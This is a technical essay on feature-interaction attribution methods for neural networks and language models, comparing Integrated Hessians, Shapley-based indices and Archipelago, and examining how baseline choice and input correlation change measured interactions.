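The function f = x₁x₂ shows where the other half goes. Moving from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) raises the output from 0 to 1, but turning on either feature alone has no effect. The mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so Γ12 and Γ21 each equal the integral of st, which is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. For Γ11, the second derivative is zero, but the slope in x₁ is x₂, which equals st on the path, so the first-order term contributes 1/4. Γ22 is also 1/4. The four terms sum to 1, as completeness requires, but Γ11 and Γ22 count half of this pure interaction as main effects.

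Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, derive the general rule. A synergy function is the Harsanyi dividend of a set of features, treated as a function of the input. They argue that if a synergy involves two features, a pairwise method should assign all of it to that pair. Integrated Hessians does not. For x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ with a zero baseline, it divides the output as follows:

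- main effect of feature 1: a²/(a + b)²
- main effect of feature 2: b²/(a + b)²
- interaction, Γ12 + Γ21: 2ab/(a + b)²

The interaction's share is at most half, and only when a = b. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ it is 200/10,201, or about 2%, and the main effect of feature 1 accounts for 98%. But if the features can only be 0 or 1, this function has the same outputs as x₁x₂, and its contrast is also 1. Integrated Hessians depends on how the function behaves between "off" and "on", which we can't observe by only switching features on and off.

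Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider some of this sensitivity an advantage. At (2, 2), the Shapley value divides the output of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ equally between the features, while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of it to x₁. They find the second split more equitable. To stop interactions from leaking into main effects, they propose an augmented version of Integrated Hessians that assigns the synergies of single features and pairs directly and uses the original method only for interactions among three or more features. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), each pair then gets 2/9 and each single feature 1/9. Their Sum of Powers method gives each pair 1/3 and single features nothing, which matches Shapley-Taylor on this function. They doubt that any one method is best for all purposes.

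Janizek and colleagues had already addressed a version of this objection when they compared their method with Shapley-Taylor, whose interaction distribution axiom rules out the leak. They replied that Shapley-Taylor does not link a feature's interactions to its Shapley value, whereas their terms sum to the Integrated Gradients score. They considered the choice between the two properties subjective.

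The link does exist, however. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, prove that a feature's own Shapley-Taylor score plus half of its pair scores equals its Shapley value. In the earlier product example this is 1 + ½(c/3 + c/3) = 1 + c/3. They also show that the terms can add up without the leak, by constructing a version of Integrated Gradients interactions that keeps feature i fully present and measures how its score changes as the other features are added. They test it on x₁ + x₁x₂², where x₂ does nothing alone. At (1, 1), Integrated Hessians gives x₂ a main effect of 4/9, while their method gives it 0 and still recovers the Integrated Gradients scores of 4/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂.

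### XOR and saturated outputs

XOR has a contrast of −2, but its four outputs alone don't define any derivatives. One smooth function that passes through them is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. At (1, 1), with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1 from its linear term and −1 from its half of the product, for a total of 0. Both features also score 0 at (0, 0), but there the input is the baseline, so there are no effects to cancel.

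Integrated Hessians distinguishes (0, 0), where all four terms are zero, from (1, 1), where each off-diagonal term is −1/2 and each diagonal term is +1/2. Janizek and colleagues found the same pattern in a neural network that computed XOR, with terms of −5.48 and +5.48. The signs of the terms are informative, but their sizes depend on the scale of the network's output and on how that output varies between the four inputs.

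Integrated Hessians integrates along a path because second derivatives at the input alone can miss an interaction. An earlier method by Cui and colleagues (2019) used the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, at the input. That would work for the polynomial above, because its mixed derivative is −2 everywhere. But the XOR network was saturated, meaning its output was flat around each of the four inputs, so all second derivatives there were zero and the Hessian showed no interaction. The path from the baseline crosses the region where the output bends, so integrating along it can detect the interaction.

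### Networks made of straight pieces

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, max(0, z), which makes the output piecewise linear. Every second derivative is zero inside each piece, and the slope changes only at the boundaries, where the second derivative does not exist. For example, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both features are 1 and 0 for the other three combinations, so its contrast is 1. If we apply the formulas and ignore the boundary, the off-diagonal terms are zero and the main effects sum to about 0.31. The method misses the interaction and violates completeness.

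Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of similar shape:

SoftPlus(z) = log(1 + e^(βz)) / β

No retraining is needed. The parameter β controls how sharp the bend is. As β grows, the second derivative becomes a taller and narrower peak, but the total change in slope remains 1, so the interaction score approaches a limit. For the example above, the formulas give:

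| β | Contrast after smoothing | Γ12 + Γ21 | Γ11 + Γ22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The output rises by exactly 1 from baseline to input in every row, but the split between interaction and main effects changes. At β = 1 the bend is so gradual that the function is almost linear between the four inputs, and most of the interaction disappears. Even with a sharp bend, the pair gets only about a third of the contrast.

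A large β makes the integral harder to approximate, because the narrow peak can fall between the points where the computer evaluates the derivative. For a one-layer network, the bound that Janizek and colleagues derive on the number of points needed grows with β². In random networks with five and ten hidden layers, the error also shrank faster with added points when β was smaller. Fewer than 300 points were generally enough, and about 50 often sufficed.

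They justify the replacement with a proof by Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) that it barely changes a network's outputs and single-feature attributions. The proof does not cover second derivatives, so an analyst should compute the interaction scores at several values of β before relying on them.

### "Not bad" in two classifiers

Janizek and colleagues compared two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". One was DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model that they fine-tuned on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a dataset of labelled film reviews. The other was a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of words, trained from scratch on the same reviews. DistilBERT was about 91% accurate on held-out reviews and the convolutional network 82%. DistilBERT classified the sentence as positive with 98.2% confidence, but the convolutional network classified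 it as negative with 97.6% confidence.

Words have no natural halfway point between absent and present, so the path runs through word embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words. The baseline was the embedding of the padding token, which normally fills unused positions. Janizek and colleagues computed the second derivatives for the individual numbers and summed them to get one score per pair of words. DistilBERT's activation function is already smooth, so they didn't need to replace it with SoftPlus.

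In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, as one would expect from negation. The convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as those of "movie" with "not" and with "bad". But the scale of DistilBERT's heat map runs to ±0.4, and the convolutional network's only to ±0.0015. Even if all 20 off-diagonal terms in the second map were at that limit, they would sum to only 0.03, so they can hardly account for a confident negative prediction. The important difference is that the convolutional network lacks the strong positive interaction between "not" and "bad".

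DistilBERT gave similar results on other reviews. "Painfully" had a negative score by itself but a large positive interaction with "funny" in "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior". In another review, the context of "nonprofessional" outweighed the word's negative main effect. Janizek and colleagues also found interactions that made little intuitive sense, and suggest that the training data may have been too sparse or that the model may have learned interactions among more than two words. These sentences are hand-picked, and the two classifiers differ in size, architecture and pre-training. The comparison therefore illustrates how one model handles negation but doesn't show why that model is more accurate.

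### A test with known interactions

For a more systematic test, Janizek and colleagues generated data with 10 independent, normally distributed features. The label was a weighted sum of 20 interactions, drawn from the 45 possible pairs. Each dataset used one form for all 20 interactions: the product, the maximum, the minimum, tanh(x_i + x_j) or cos(x_i + x_j). A small ReLU network trained on the tanh version made predictions that correlated above 0.99 with the labels.

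The researchers then adapted a benchmark called Remove and Retrain. They used each method to rank the pairs by interaction strength, then removed the interactions in that order by multiplying each one's contribution to the label by random noise. After each removal, they retrained the network five times. A better ranking should make the error rise faster, because the largest contributions become noise first.

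The preprint by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) says in its text that Integrated Hessians beat all existing methods on all five interaction types, but a figure caption makes an exception for the sampled Shapley interaction index. The journal version agrees with the caption. It reports that Integrated Hessians performed as well as the sampled Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index, and better than four methods without a Shapley basis, including the Hessian at the input.

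The tie is unsurprising. The labels contain only pairwise interactions, so the two Shapley-based indices agree on any network that has learned them accurately. The test also depends only on how the interactions are ranked, not on the size of their scores. When every interaction is a product, Integrated Hessians assigns half of each one to main effects. This does not change the ranking of the interactions, so the benchmark could not have detected the leak that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe.

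Speed is a clearer advantage. Janizek and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 inputs to five-layer networks with 5, 50 and 500 features. They estimated the Shapley interaction index using 200 samples. With 500 features, this calculation could not finish, and they projected that it would have taken 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians finished because standard software can compute many second derivatives in parallel on a graphics processor. Janizek and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that it was slower than the alternatives when there were few features.

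### Four negative adjectives with positive interactions

Integrated Hessians gives a less intuitive result for the sentence "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". DistilBERT classified it as negative, yet the four adjectives interacted positively with one another. Janizek and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that each negative word adds less as the sentence contains more of them. The model was 99.81% confident that "a bad movie" was negative, and three more adjectives raised its confidence only to 99.84%.

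In 2020, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, used the same sentence to argue that such scores are not interpretable as attributions. In their view, a reader who asks what "bad" and "awful" contribute together should get a negative number. Their alternative, Archipelago, has two parts. ArchDetect finds the pairs that interact and merges overlapping pairs into groups. ArchAttribute then scores each group I by adding it to the baseline:

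score(I) = f(group present, everything else at baseline) − f(baseline)

Suppose the output is 0 with neither adjective, −1 with either one and still −1 with both. The contrast is −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = +1, while the ArchAttribute score is −1. Both are correct, because the two adjectives together make the output negative, but less negative than the sum of their separate effects.

Tsang and colleagues tested the scores against human sentiment ratings of phrases, using BERT, a larger relative of DistilBERT. Among the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores, the correlation with the ratings was 0.836 for ArchAttribute and 0.128 for Integrated Hessians. Janizek and colleagues call this a faulty comparison, because ArchAttribute measures a group's total contribution, while Integrated Hessians measures how far the group departs from additivity. They prove that if a group does not interact with anything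 outside it, its ArchAttribute score is the Shapley value of the group treated as a single player. Their reply is convincing, since people who rate "bad, awful" are also judging the total. The low correlation still shows that a positive interaction score is easily misread as positive sentiment.

ArchDetect is closer to the other interaction measures. For each pair, it squares the interaction contrast with all other features absent and with all of them present, then averages the two squares. In the majority of three, where the contrasts are +1 and −1, this gives 1, while the Shapley interaction index gives 0. But in a majority of five, a pair interacts only when one or two of the other three features are present, so both contrasts are zero and ArchDetect misses the interaction.

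Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixed backgrounds rarely matter. On four synthetic functions with 40 features, ArchDetect ranked the interacting pairs perfectly, while the Shapley interaction index was near chance on three of them. But Tsang and colleagues had designed the functions around interactions at ArchDetect's two backgrounds, so the result is weak evidence about functions like the majority of five.

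### Second derivatives in larger language models

Full pairwise Hessians become impractical in larger language models. For a prompt of 512 tokens (words or word pieces), with 4,096 numbers per embedding, the Hessian has more than four trillion entries. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the Hessian by random vectors instead of writing it out, which requires only modest changes to the usual derivative calculation. It then combines the result with a measure of attention flow and the effect of masking each token. The paper applies this method to models including GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1, with 70 billion.

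The Hessian component does not measure interactions between tokens, although Pramanik and colleagues describe it as capturing interaction effects. Each random vector is non-zero only in one token's embedding, and the calculation keeps only the part of the product that belongs to the same token, so the mixed derivatives between two tokens drop out. If each token were a single number and the output were x₁x₂, the Hessian component would be zero for both tokens, although their contrast is 1. The component also uses the Hessian at the input rather than along a path from a baseline, so it can vanish where the output is saturated.

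HETA outperformed nine other attribution methods in its developers' tests, which evaluate scores for single tokens. With GPT-J on a task that requires linking distant words, it scored 10.3 on a measure of how well attributions predict the effect of perturbing the input, compared with 2.05 for the next best method. It also needs more time and memory, and for Llama the researchers computed second derivatives only in the last six layers.

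Baniecki and colleagues score pairs of tokens in a recent language model, Gemma 3, without using second derivatives. They start from AttnLRP, which scores single tokens by passing the output backwards through the network. They then mask the other tokens in different combinations and measure how each token's score changes. In a prompt about a vegan recipe, the strongest interactions included "honey" with "butter" and "is" with "vegan". The scores are directional, so one token can affect another's score more than the reverse. Baniecki and colleagues describe the analysis as a qualitative showcase on a few prompts, and note that a rigorous comparison would need to test whether removing the highest-scoring pairs changes the output as predicted.

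## Models trained on known grammars: how the baseline changes the interaction

Janizek and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline for their film reviews, but they could have chosen a different one, since a word has no natural "off" state. An interaction contrast compares the input with the baseline, so changing the baseline can change the interaction's size and even its sign.

For the product f = x₁x₂ and a baseline (b₁, b₂), the contrast is

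x₁x₂ − x₁b₂ − b₁x₂ + b₁b₂ = (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂)

At the input (2, 3) the output is 6, and the baseline determines how the 6 divides into parts:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Effect of x₁ alone | Effect of x₂ alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | −1 | 6 | −2 |

The last interaction is negative because x₁ falls from 3 at the baseline to 2 at the input, while x₂ rises from 1 to 3.

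Cues with two levels behave in the same way. Suppose a prompt is either polite or curt, and either in English or in French. Neither tone is obviously the absent one. If C is the contrast with curt French as the baseline, then treating "polite" as the absent tone gives

f(curt, English) − f(curt, French) − f(polite, English) + f(polite, French) = −C

Swapping the levels of both cues gives C again. A "positive interaction" between tone and language therefore has no meaning without stated baseline levels.

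The baseline of a third cue can also change the measured interaction between the other two. In the three-cue version of network B, moving "supposedly" from the input to the baseline sentence lowers the dividend of "never" and "boring" from 3.5 to 0.5 and their Shapley-Taylor score from 2.5 to 1.5. The Shapley interaction index stays at 2.0, but it can change with four or more cues.

### Three languages with known rules

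To find out which baselines give the right answer, researchers need a network whose interactions they already know. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to distinguish the well-formed strings of an artificial language from slightly corrupted copies. The networks had a single layer of 20 units and classified every training and test string correctly. The paper reports results for LSTMs, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time, but transformers gave similar results.

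In the simplest language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random, so only the first two should interact. Take an idealised network that outputs 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for others, and an input that begins with "aa". The contrast of the first two symbols depends on the symbols that replace them:

| First two symbols of the baseline | Contrast |
|---|---|
| cc | 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 |
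| bc | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| ab | 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0 |

The baselines "bc" and "ab" both produce an output of 0, but only "bc" reveals the interaction, so a neutral output is not enough to make a baseline suitable.

Jumelet and Zuidema compared seven scores. Five were the Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor, Integrated Hessians, the Hessian at the input, and that Hessian multiplied by the input embeddings. The other two, Archipelago and Group Ablation, measure a pair's total effect rather than its interaction. Archipelago adds the pair to the baseline, and Group Ablation removes it from the input. For each symbol, they ranked its scores with all other symbols and recorded the position of its true partner, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. Random scores average about 0.5.

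With zero embeddings as the baseline, the Shapley interaction index scored 0.70 on the first language and Shapley-Taylor scored 0.83. Both scored 1.00 when the researchers averaged over baselines sampled from either well-formed or corrupted strings. Integrated Hessians scored 1.00 with well-formed samples but 0.31 with corrupted ones, while Archipelago scored 0.24 with well-formed samples and 1.00 with corrupted ones. Archipelago probably did better with corrupted samples because adding a matching pair can repair a corrupted string, whereas a well-formed string needs no repair.

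The second language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, and each bracket should interact most with its matching bracket. Here the researchers added a baseline that replaces every round bracket with a square one and vice versa. They also tested the conditional value function, which replaces the removed brackets with ones that fit those still present.

| Method | Zero embedding | Bracket types swapped | Average over well-formed strings | Conditional |
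|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Group Ablation | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | not tested |
| Archipelago | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.25 | not tested |

The idealised network shows why the swapped brackets work so well. With all other brackets unchanged, changing one member of a matched pair breaks the string and changing both repairs it, so the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. If the two brackets are not partners, changing both leaves the string broken, so the contrast is only 1. However, this baseline requires knowing the grammar, and Jumelet and Zuidema point out that it is unclear how to transfer it to natural language.

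They also argue that a network can reach perfect accuracy only by using the grammatical rules. That doesn't hold for the brackets, because a network could detect every corruption by counting, without tracking which bracket closes which. Each corrupted string differs from a well-formed one by a single bracket, which always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type. The interaction scores are better evidence that the network uses the rules. A network that only counted would treat all closing round brackets alike, so an opening round bracket would have the same Shapley interaction index with each of them, and the index could not have ranked the true partner first so reliably.

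On the third language, palindromes, the Shapley interaction index scored 1.00 when the baseline averaged over well-formed strings, 0.93 when it used a mapping that replaced symbols but preserved the palindrome, and 0.47 when it used zero embeddings. The best baseline therefore differed between languages. With a suitable baseline, both Shapley indices could recover all three grammars, but Integrated Hessians recovered only the first.

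### The best baselines did not transfer to RoBERTa

Jumelet and Zuidema then tested RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, after fine-tuning it to classify English sentences as acceptable or unacceptable. Nobody knows which words should interact in such a model, so they used syntax as a substitute. A parser linked each word to the word it depends on, such as an adjective to its noun, and the researchers measured how highly that pair ranked. The sentences had at most 14 tokens, short enough to compute the Shapley-based indices exactly.

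| Method | Zero embedding | Padding token | Words sampled independently | Words sampled jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Group Ablation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.58 | 0.52 | not tested | not tested |

Zero embeddings did badly on the artificial languages but gave both Shapley indices their highest scores on RoBERTa. Jumelet and Zuidema take this as a sign that zero is a more neutral value in RoBERTa's embedding space. The scores don't establish this, because they only measure how closely the interactions resemble a parse tree, and the model may not use one. They also warn against strong claims about faithfulness here. They call the general difficulty the Attribution Generalisation problem: a method that works on a small, controlled task may not work on a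 large language model.

Their comparison also omits two obvious baselines. They postponed the conditional baseline, which had done well on brackets, and did not try RoBERTa's mask token, even though the model had learned in pre-training to treat it as a missing word.

### Syntax and idioms in GPT-2 and BERT

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, also looked for linguistic structure in interactions, but used a single baseline for text. They replaced tokens with the padding token in GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which predicts masked tokens from the words on both sides. Their score, based on the Shapley-Taylor index, is

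‖φ(∅) − φ(A) − φ(B) + φ(A, B)‖ / ‖φ(∅)‖

where the brackets list the ablated tokens. Each φ is a vector with one number for every possible output token, and the double bars denote its length. Dividing by the length of the output vector without ablation makes scores from different sentences easier to compare. The score has no sign, however, so it cannot show whether two words reinforce or weaken each other's effects.

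In both models, interactions were stronger between nearby tokens and between tokens close to the one being predicted. The researchers therefore controlled for both distances when they tested the effect of syntax. In BERT, words close together in the parse tree interacted more strongly, while GPT-2 showed little sign of this.

The published version of the study, *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025), reports the opposite. GPT-2 has the consistent relationship with syntax, while BERT's correlations are positive in some cases and negative in others. This version shortened the inputs from 50 tokens to 20 and estimated the scores by sampling random orderings, but it is unclear which change reversed the result. The paper calls GPT-2's correlation strong, although the values at each distance lie between −0.05 and −0.09. Neither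 version is good evidence that one type of model relies more on syntax than the other.

The result for idioms changed less between versions. In both, BERT had stronger interactions between tokens in the same multiword expression, such as "kick the bucket", than between other tokens at similar distances. GPT-2 showed this only at larger distances in the 2024 version, but at all distances in the 2025 version. In the 2025 version, Singhvi and colleagues also found stronger interactions in true idioms such as "close call" than in common phrases such as "near miss", whose words keep their usual meanings. This suggests that the interactions reflect meaning as well as how often words occur together.

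### Ways to make a word absent

The padding token is one of several substitutes for a missing word, and each of them gives the network a different kind of input.

| Method | What the network has to process | Distance from training data |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | a vector that belongs to no word | far |
| Padding token | a filler that training normally hides | far, if the network can attend to it |
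| Mask token | a marker for a missing word | near for models trained with masks, far for others |
| Deletion | a shorter text | near only if the remaining text reads naturally |
| Neutral replacement | a complete sentence with other words | near, if the wording is natural |
| Average over unrelated samples | many texts with words that may not fit | often far |
| Average over fitting samples | many texts with plausible words | near |

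The mask token is the strongest candidate for a baseline that means "no information", but only in a model that has learned this meaning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it as the baseline for Integrated Gradients in a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked positions. Most chatbots predict one token after another and have no trained equivalent. Even for BERT, which is trained with masks, a sentence with nearly every word masked is unusual, because pre-training hides only about 15% of the tokens.

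Deletion uses only ordinary words but can change the meaning of what remains. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that classify table rows, gives the example of removing the "5" from "Age: 50", which leaves "Age: 0". To avoid this, it deletes the whole field, label and value together. A model still produces an output when all the text is deleted, so *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) measures that output and uses it as the reference instead of assuming it is zero.

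Neutral replacement keeps the sentence intact, but someone has to decide what counts as neutral. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, explain why FinBERT, a model for financial text, gave a sentence about a company's strong quarterly earnings a sentiment score of 0.94. Their baseline sentence said only that the company had reported a financial statement, and it scored −0.04. Relative to this baseline, "strong" had a Shapley value of 0.95 and "earnings" only 0.05. The effect of "earnings" would probably have been larger if the baseline had mentioned losses instead.

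Averaging over sampled replacements avoids dependence on a single one, but when inputs are correlated, it also matters whether the samples fit the rest of the sentence. A conditional average, which uses samples that do fit, can restore the missing cue. If the rest of the sentence strongly implies "not", most of the sampled replacements will be negations too.

Recent tests of baselines mainly concern scores for single tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that evaluation results depend on how tokens are removed and recommends comparing methods only under the same procedure. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) repeated its whole benchmark with padding tokens in place of zero embeddings. One of its own methods was still best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and for LLaMA and Qwen models the ranking against rival methods did not change. This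 supports comparisons between methods, but a stable ranking is little evidence of the size or sign of a particular interaction.

### Learning the baseline from the network

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, let the network determine the baseline. They argue that a good baseline should switch off every interaction a feature takes part in without creating new ones. Their example is

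f = w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3)

at the input (3, 4). With the baseline (2, 3), the only non-zero dividend is the pair's, which equals w. With (1, 1), the pair's dividend is 6w, the single features get −4w and −3w, and the constant is 2w. The output is w in both cases. Ren and colleagues prove that for a product of this kind, m wrong baseline values can turn one interaction into as many as 2^m separate terms.

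Their method therefore searches for the baseline that gives the simplest explanation, by penalising effects that involve few features. To test it, they masked random parts of images and measured how much interaction remained or newly appeared relative to the original image, after subtracting the level found in pure noise, so lower values are better.

| Images | Zero | Mean | Blur | Conditional | Learned |
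|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The learned baseline did best on both datasets, as expected, since the test closely resembles its training goal. The test used only 20 images from each dataset. Among the older methods, the mean was best for digits and worst for photographs, which agrees with the grammar experiments' finding that no fixed baseline is best everywhere.

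Choosing the baseline that gives the simplest explanation is also a questionable way to define a feature's absence. The function x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ + 1 equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1), so relative to the baseline (−1, −1) it has one interaction and no separate effects. But if the features count how often two words occur in a text, they cannot equal −1. Although the baseline (0, 0) gives four terms, it represents a text with neither word, which is what most readers would understand by "absent".

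### The baseline as a control condition

For someone who manipulates two cues in a prompt, the baseline plays the role of the control condition in an experiment. In network B, the contrast is 1.5, the effect of "boring" next to "never", minus its effect next to whatever takes the place of "never". These invented numbers show how much depends on that choice:

| Control for "never" | Effect of "boring" with the control | Interaction contrast |
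|---|---|---|
| neutral filler | −2.0 | 3.5 |
| "always" | −2.4 | 3.9 |
| "hardly" | +1.0 | 0.5 |
| "not" | +1.9 | −0.4 |

All four contrasts are correct, but they measure different things. Using the filler as the baseline shows how "never" changes the effect of "boring" compared with no adverb, while using "not" shows whether "never" reverses that effect more strongly than another negation does. An experimenter should decide on the question first, then choose a control that differs from the treatment only in the relevant respect. For example, if the treatment is a sentence that names an expert, a sentence of similar length that names nobody is a better control than deleting the sentence, which also shortens the prompt.

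The fixed parts of the prompt are also part of the control condition. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked the words of multiple-choice questions and their answer options, and computed interactions under pairs of equivalent templates. In one pair, the only change was putting "Answers" in capitals. When changing the template changed the model's answer, about half of the larger interactions reversed sign, and most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

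Interactions among many words were the least stable. In one example, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" only moved from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. A contrast of two cues is therefore less affected than a high-order dividend. An experimenter should still repeat the contrast with several templates and controls, and report the four outputs for each so that readers can recalculate it from the baseline they prefer.

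## An additive function of correlated inputs that appears to interact

The two inputs of a network that computes F = x₁ + x₂ do not interact. If both inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ, the baseline and marginal value functions give the pair an interaction of zero for any ρ, but the conditional value function gives −ρ(x₁ + x₂). At the input (1, 1) with ρ = 0.8, this is −1.6, almost as large in magnitude as the output of 2.

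### What one input reveals about the other

The difference comes from the values that replace an absent input. When x₂ is absent, its replacements average 0 under the marginal value function but ρx₁ under the conditional one, which takes the known x₁ into account. The four conditional values are therefore:

- v(∅) = 0
- v({1}) = x₁ + ρx₁ = (1 + ρ)x₁
- v({2}) = x₂ + ρx₂ = (1 + ρ)x₂
- v({1, 2}) = x₁ + x₂

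Their interaction contrast is (x₁ + x₂) − (1 + ρ)x₁ − (1 + ρ)x₂ + 0 = −ρ(x₁ + x₂). At (1, 1) with ρ = 0.8, the three value functions compare as follows.

| Inputs present | Baseline (0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |

Suppose someone predicts the output while learning the inputs one at a time. They start with an estimate of 0 and raise it to 1.8 when they learn that x₁ = 1, adding 1 for x₁ itself and 0.8 because x₂ is probably high too. Learning that x₂ = 1 then adds only 0.2. If they had learned x₂ first, it would have added 1.8. Knowing x₁ therefore reduces the effect of x₂ by 1.6, and this reduction is the interaction. It measures how much information the two inputs share, even though the network only adds them.

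The sign of the interaction does not reliably indicate redundancy either. At (−1, −1) the interaction is +1.6, and at (1, −1) it is zero. Since the interaction term equals −ρ times the output, its variance is ρ² times the variance of the output, or 64% for ρ = 0.8. An analyst who mistook this term for the network's behaviour would find a strong interaction almost everywhere in the data.

### Linear and product functions

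Fumagalli and colleagues derive the effects for any linear function of two normally distributed inputs, with or without a product term. The formulas are shorter if we measure each input in standard deviations from its mean, which changes only the coefficients and the constant.

| Value function | β₁x₁ + β₂x₂: effect of x₁ | β₁x₁ + β₂x₂: interaction | γx₁x₂: effect of x₁ | γx₁x₂: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
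| Baseline | β₁(x₁ − b₁) | 0 | γb₂(x₁ − b₁) | γ(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂) |
| Marginal | β₁x₁ | 0 | −γρ | γ(x₁x₂ + ρ) |
| Conditional | (β₁ + ρβ₂)x₁ | −ρ(β₂x₁ + β₁x₂) | γρ(x₁² − 1) | γ(x₁x₂ + ρ − ρx₁² − ρx₂²) |

For a function with both parts, each entry is the sum of the entries for the two parts. If β₂ = 0, the linear function does not depend on x₂, but the conditional interaction is still −ρβ₁x₂. A feature that the network does not use can therefore have a nonzero conditional interaction with a feature that it uses.

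The marginal interaction also depends on ρ if the function contains a product. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with ρ = 0.8, the interaction is 1 with a zero baseline, 1.8 with the marginal value function and 0.2 with the conditional one. When both inputs are absent, the marginal value function draws them together from the data, and their product averages 0.8 because they are correlated. When only one is present, it draws the other independently, and the product averages 0. The product is 1 when both are present, so the marginal interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0.8 = 1.8.

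Correlation can change the size of a marginal interaction, but it can't create one in a function that has none. Suppose the output is the sum of one part that doesn't depend on x₁ and another that doesn't depend on x₂. The average of the first part is the same whether x₁ is present or absent, so that part cancels from the contrast. The second part cancels for the same reason, with x₂ in place of x₁. The interaction is therefore zero for every background, however many other features the network has.

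This guarantee applies to scores for one input, but not to global scores based on variance. For x₁ + x₂, each input alone accounts for a variance of 1, but the two together have a variance of 2 + 2ρ. The pair's dividend is therefore 2ρ, even with the marginal value function. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that such covariance terms distort the global dividends whenever features are dependent. In their model of California house prices, latitude and longitude had a negative global interaction, which they interpret as redundancy. With independent features the dividend would be a variance and could not be negative, so the negative value shows that dependence affected the score. Other decompositions are designed to handle dependence.

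### Combinations missing from the training data

The marginal value function can only break the correlation by pairing values that may never occur together, which Fumagalli and colleagues call extrapolation. With x₁ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, about 16% of the marginal draws put x₂ below −1, but only about 0.1% of real cases with x₁ = 1 have x₂ that low. At ρ = 0.99, only about 13% of the draws fall in the range that contains 95% of the real cases. Most of the average then comes from the network's responses to inputs unlike any in its training data.

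This matters because those responses can determine the interaction. For example, x₁x₂ is a pure interaction, while x₁² ignores x₂. At ρ = 0.99 the mean squared difference between them is 0.02, about 1% of the variance of either function, and it shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1. Their interactions at (2, 2) still differ greatly under two of the value functions.

| Value function | Interaction in x₁x₂ | Interaction in x₁² |
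|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Marginal | 4.99 | 0 |
| Conditional | −2.93 | −2.94 |

A network trained on such data could learn either function, or a mixture of the two, with almost the same error. Its architecture, its random starting weights and the details of its training would determine which it learned. The baseline and marginal contrasts show which function a network has learned, because they evaluate it on inputs where the two functions differ. The data contain almost no evidence about which function the network should have learned, so no contrast can show that.

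The conditional contrast has the opposite weakness. It barely uses the network's responses away from the data, so it is nearly the same for both functions, even though one of them has no interaction.

### Explaining the network or explaining the data

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about which of the two value functions to use, though mainly for Shapley values of single features. "Interventional" and "off-manifold" usually refer to the marginal version, and "observational" and "on-manifold" to the conditional one.

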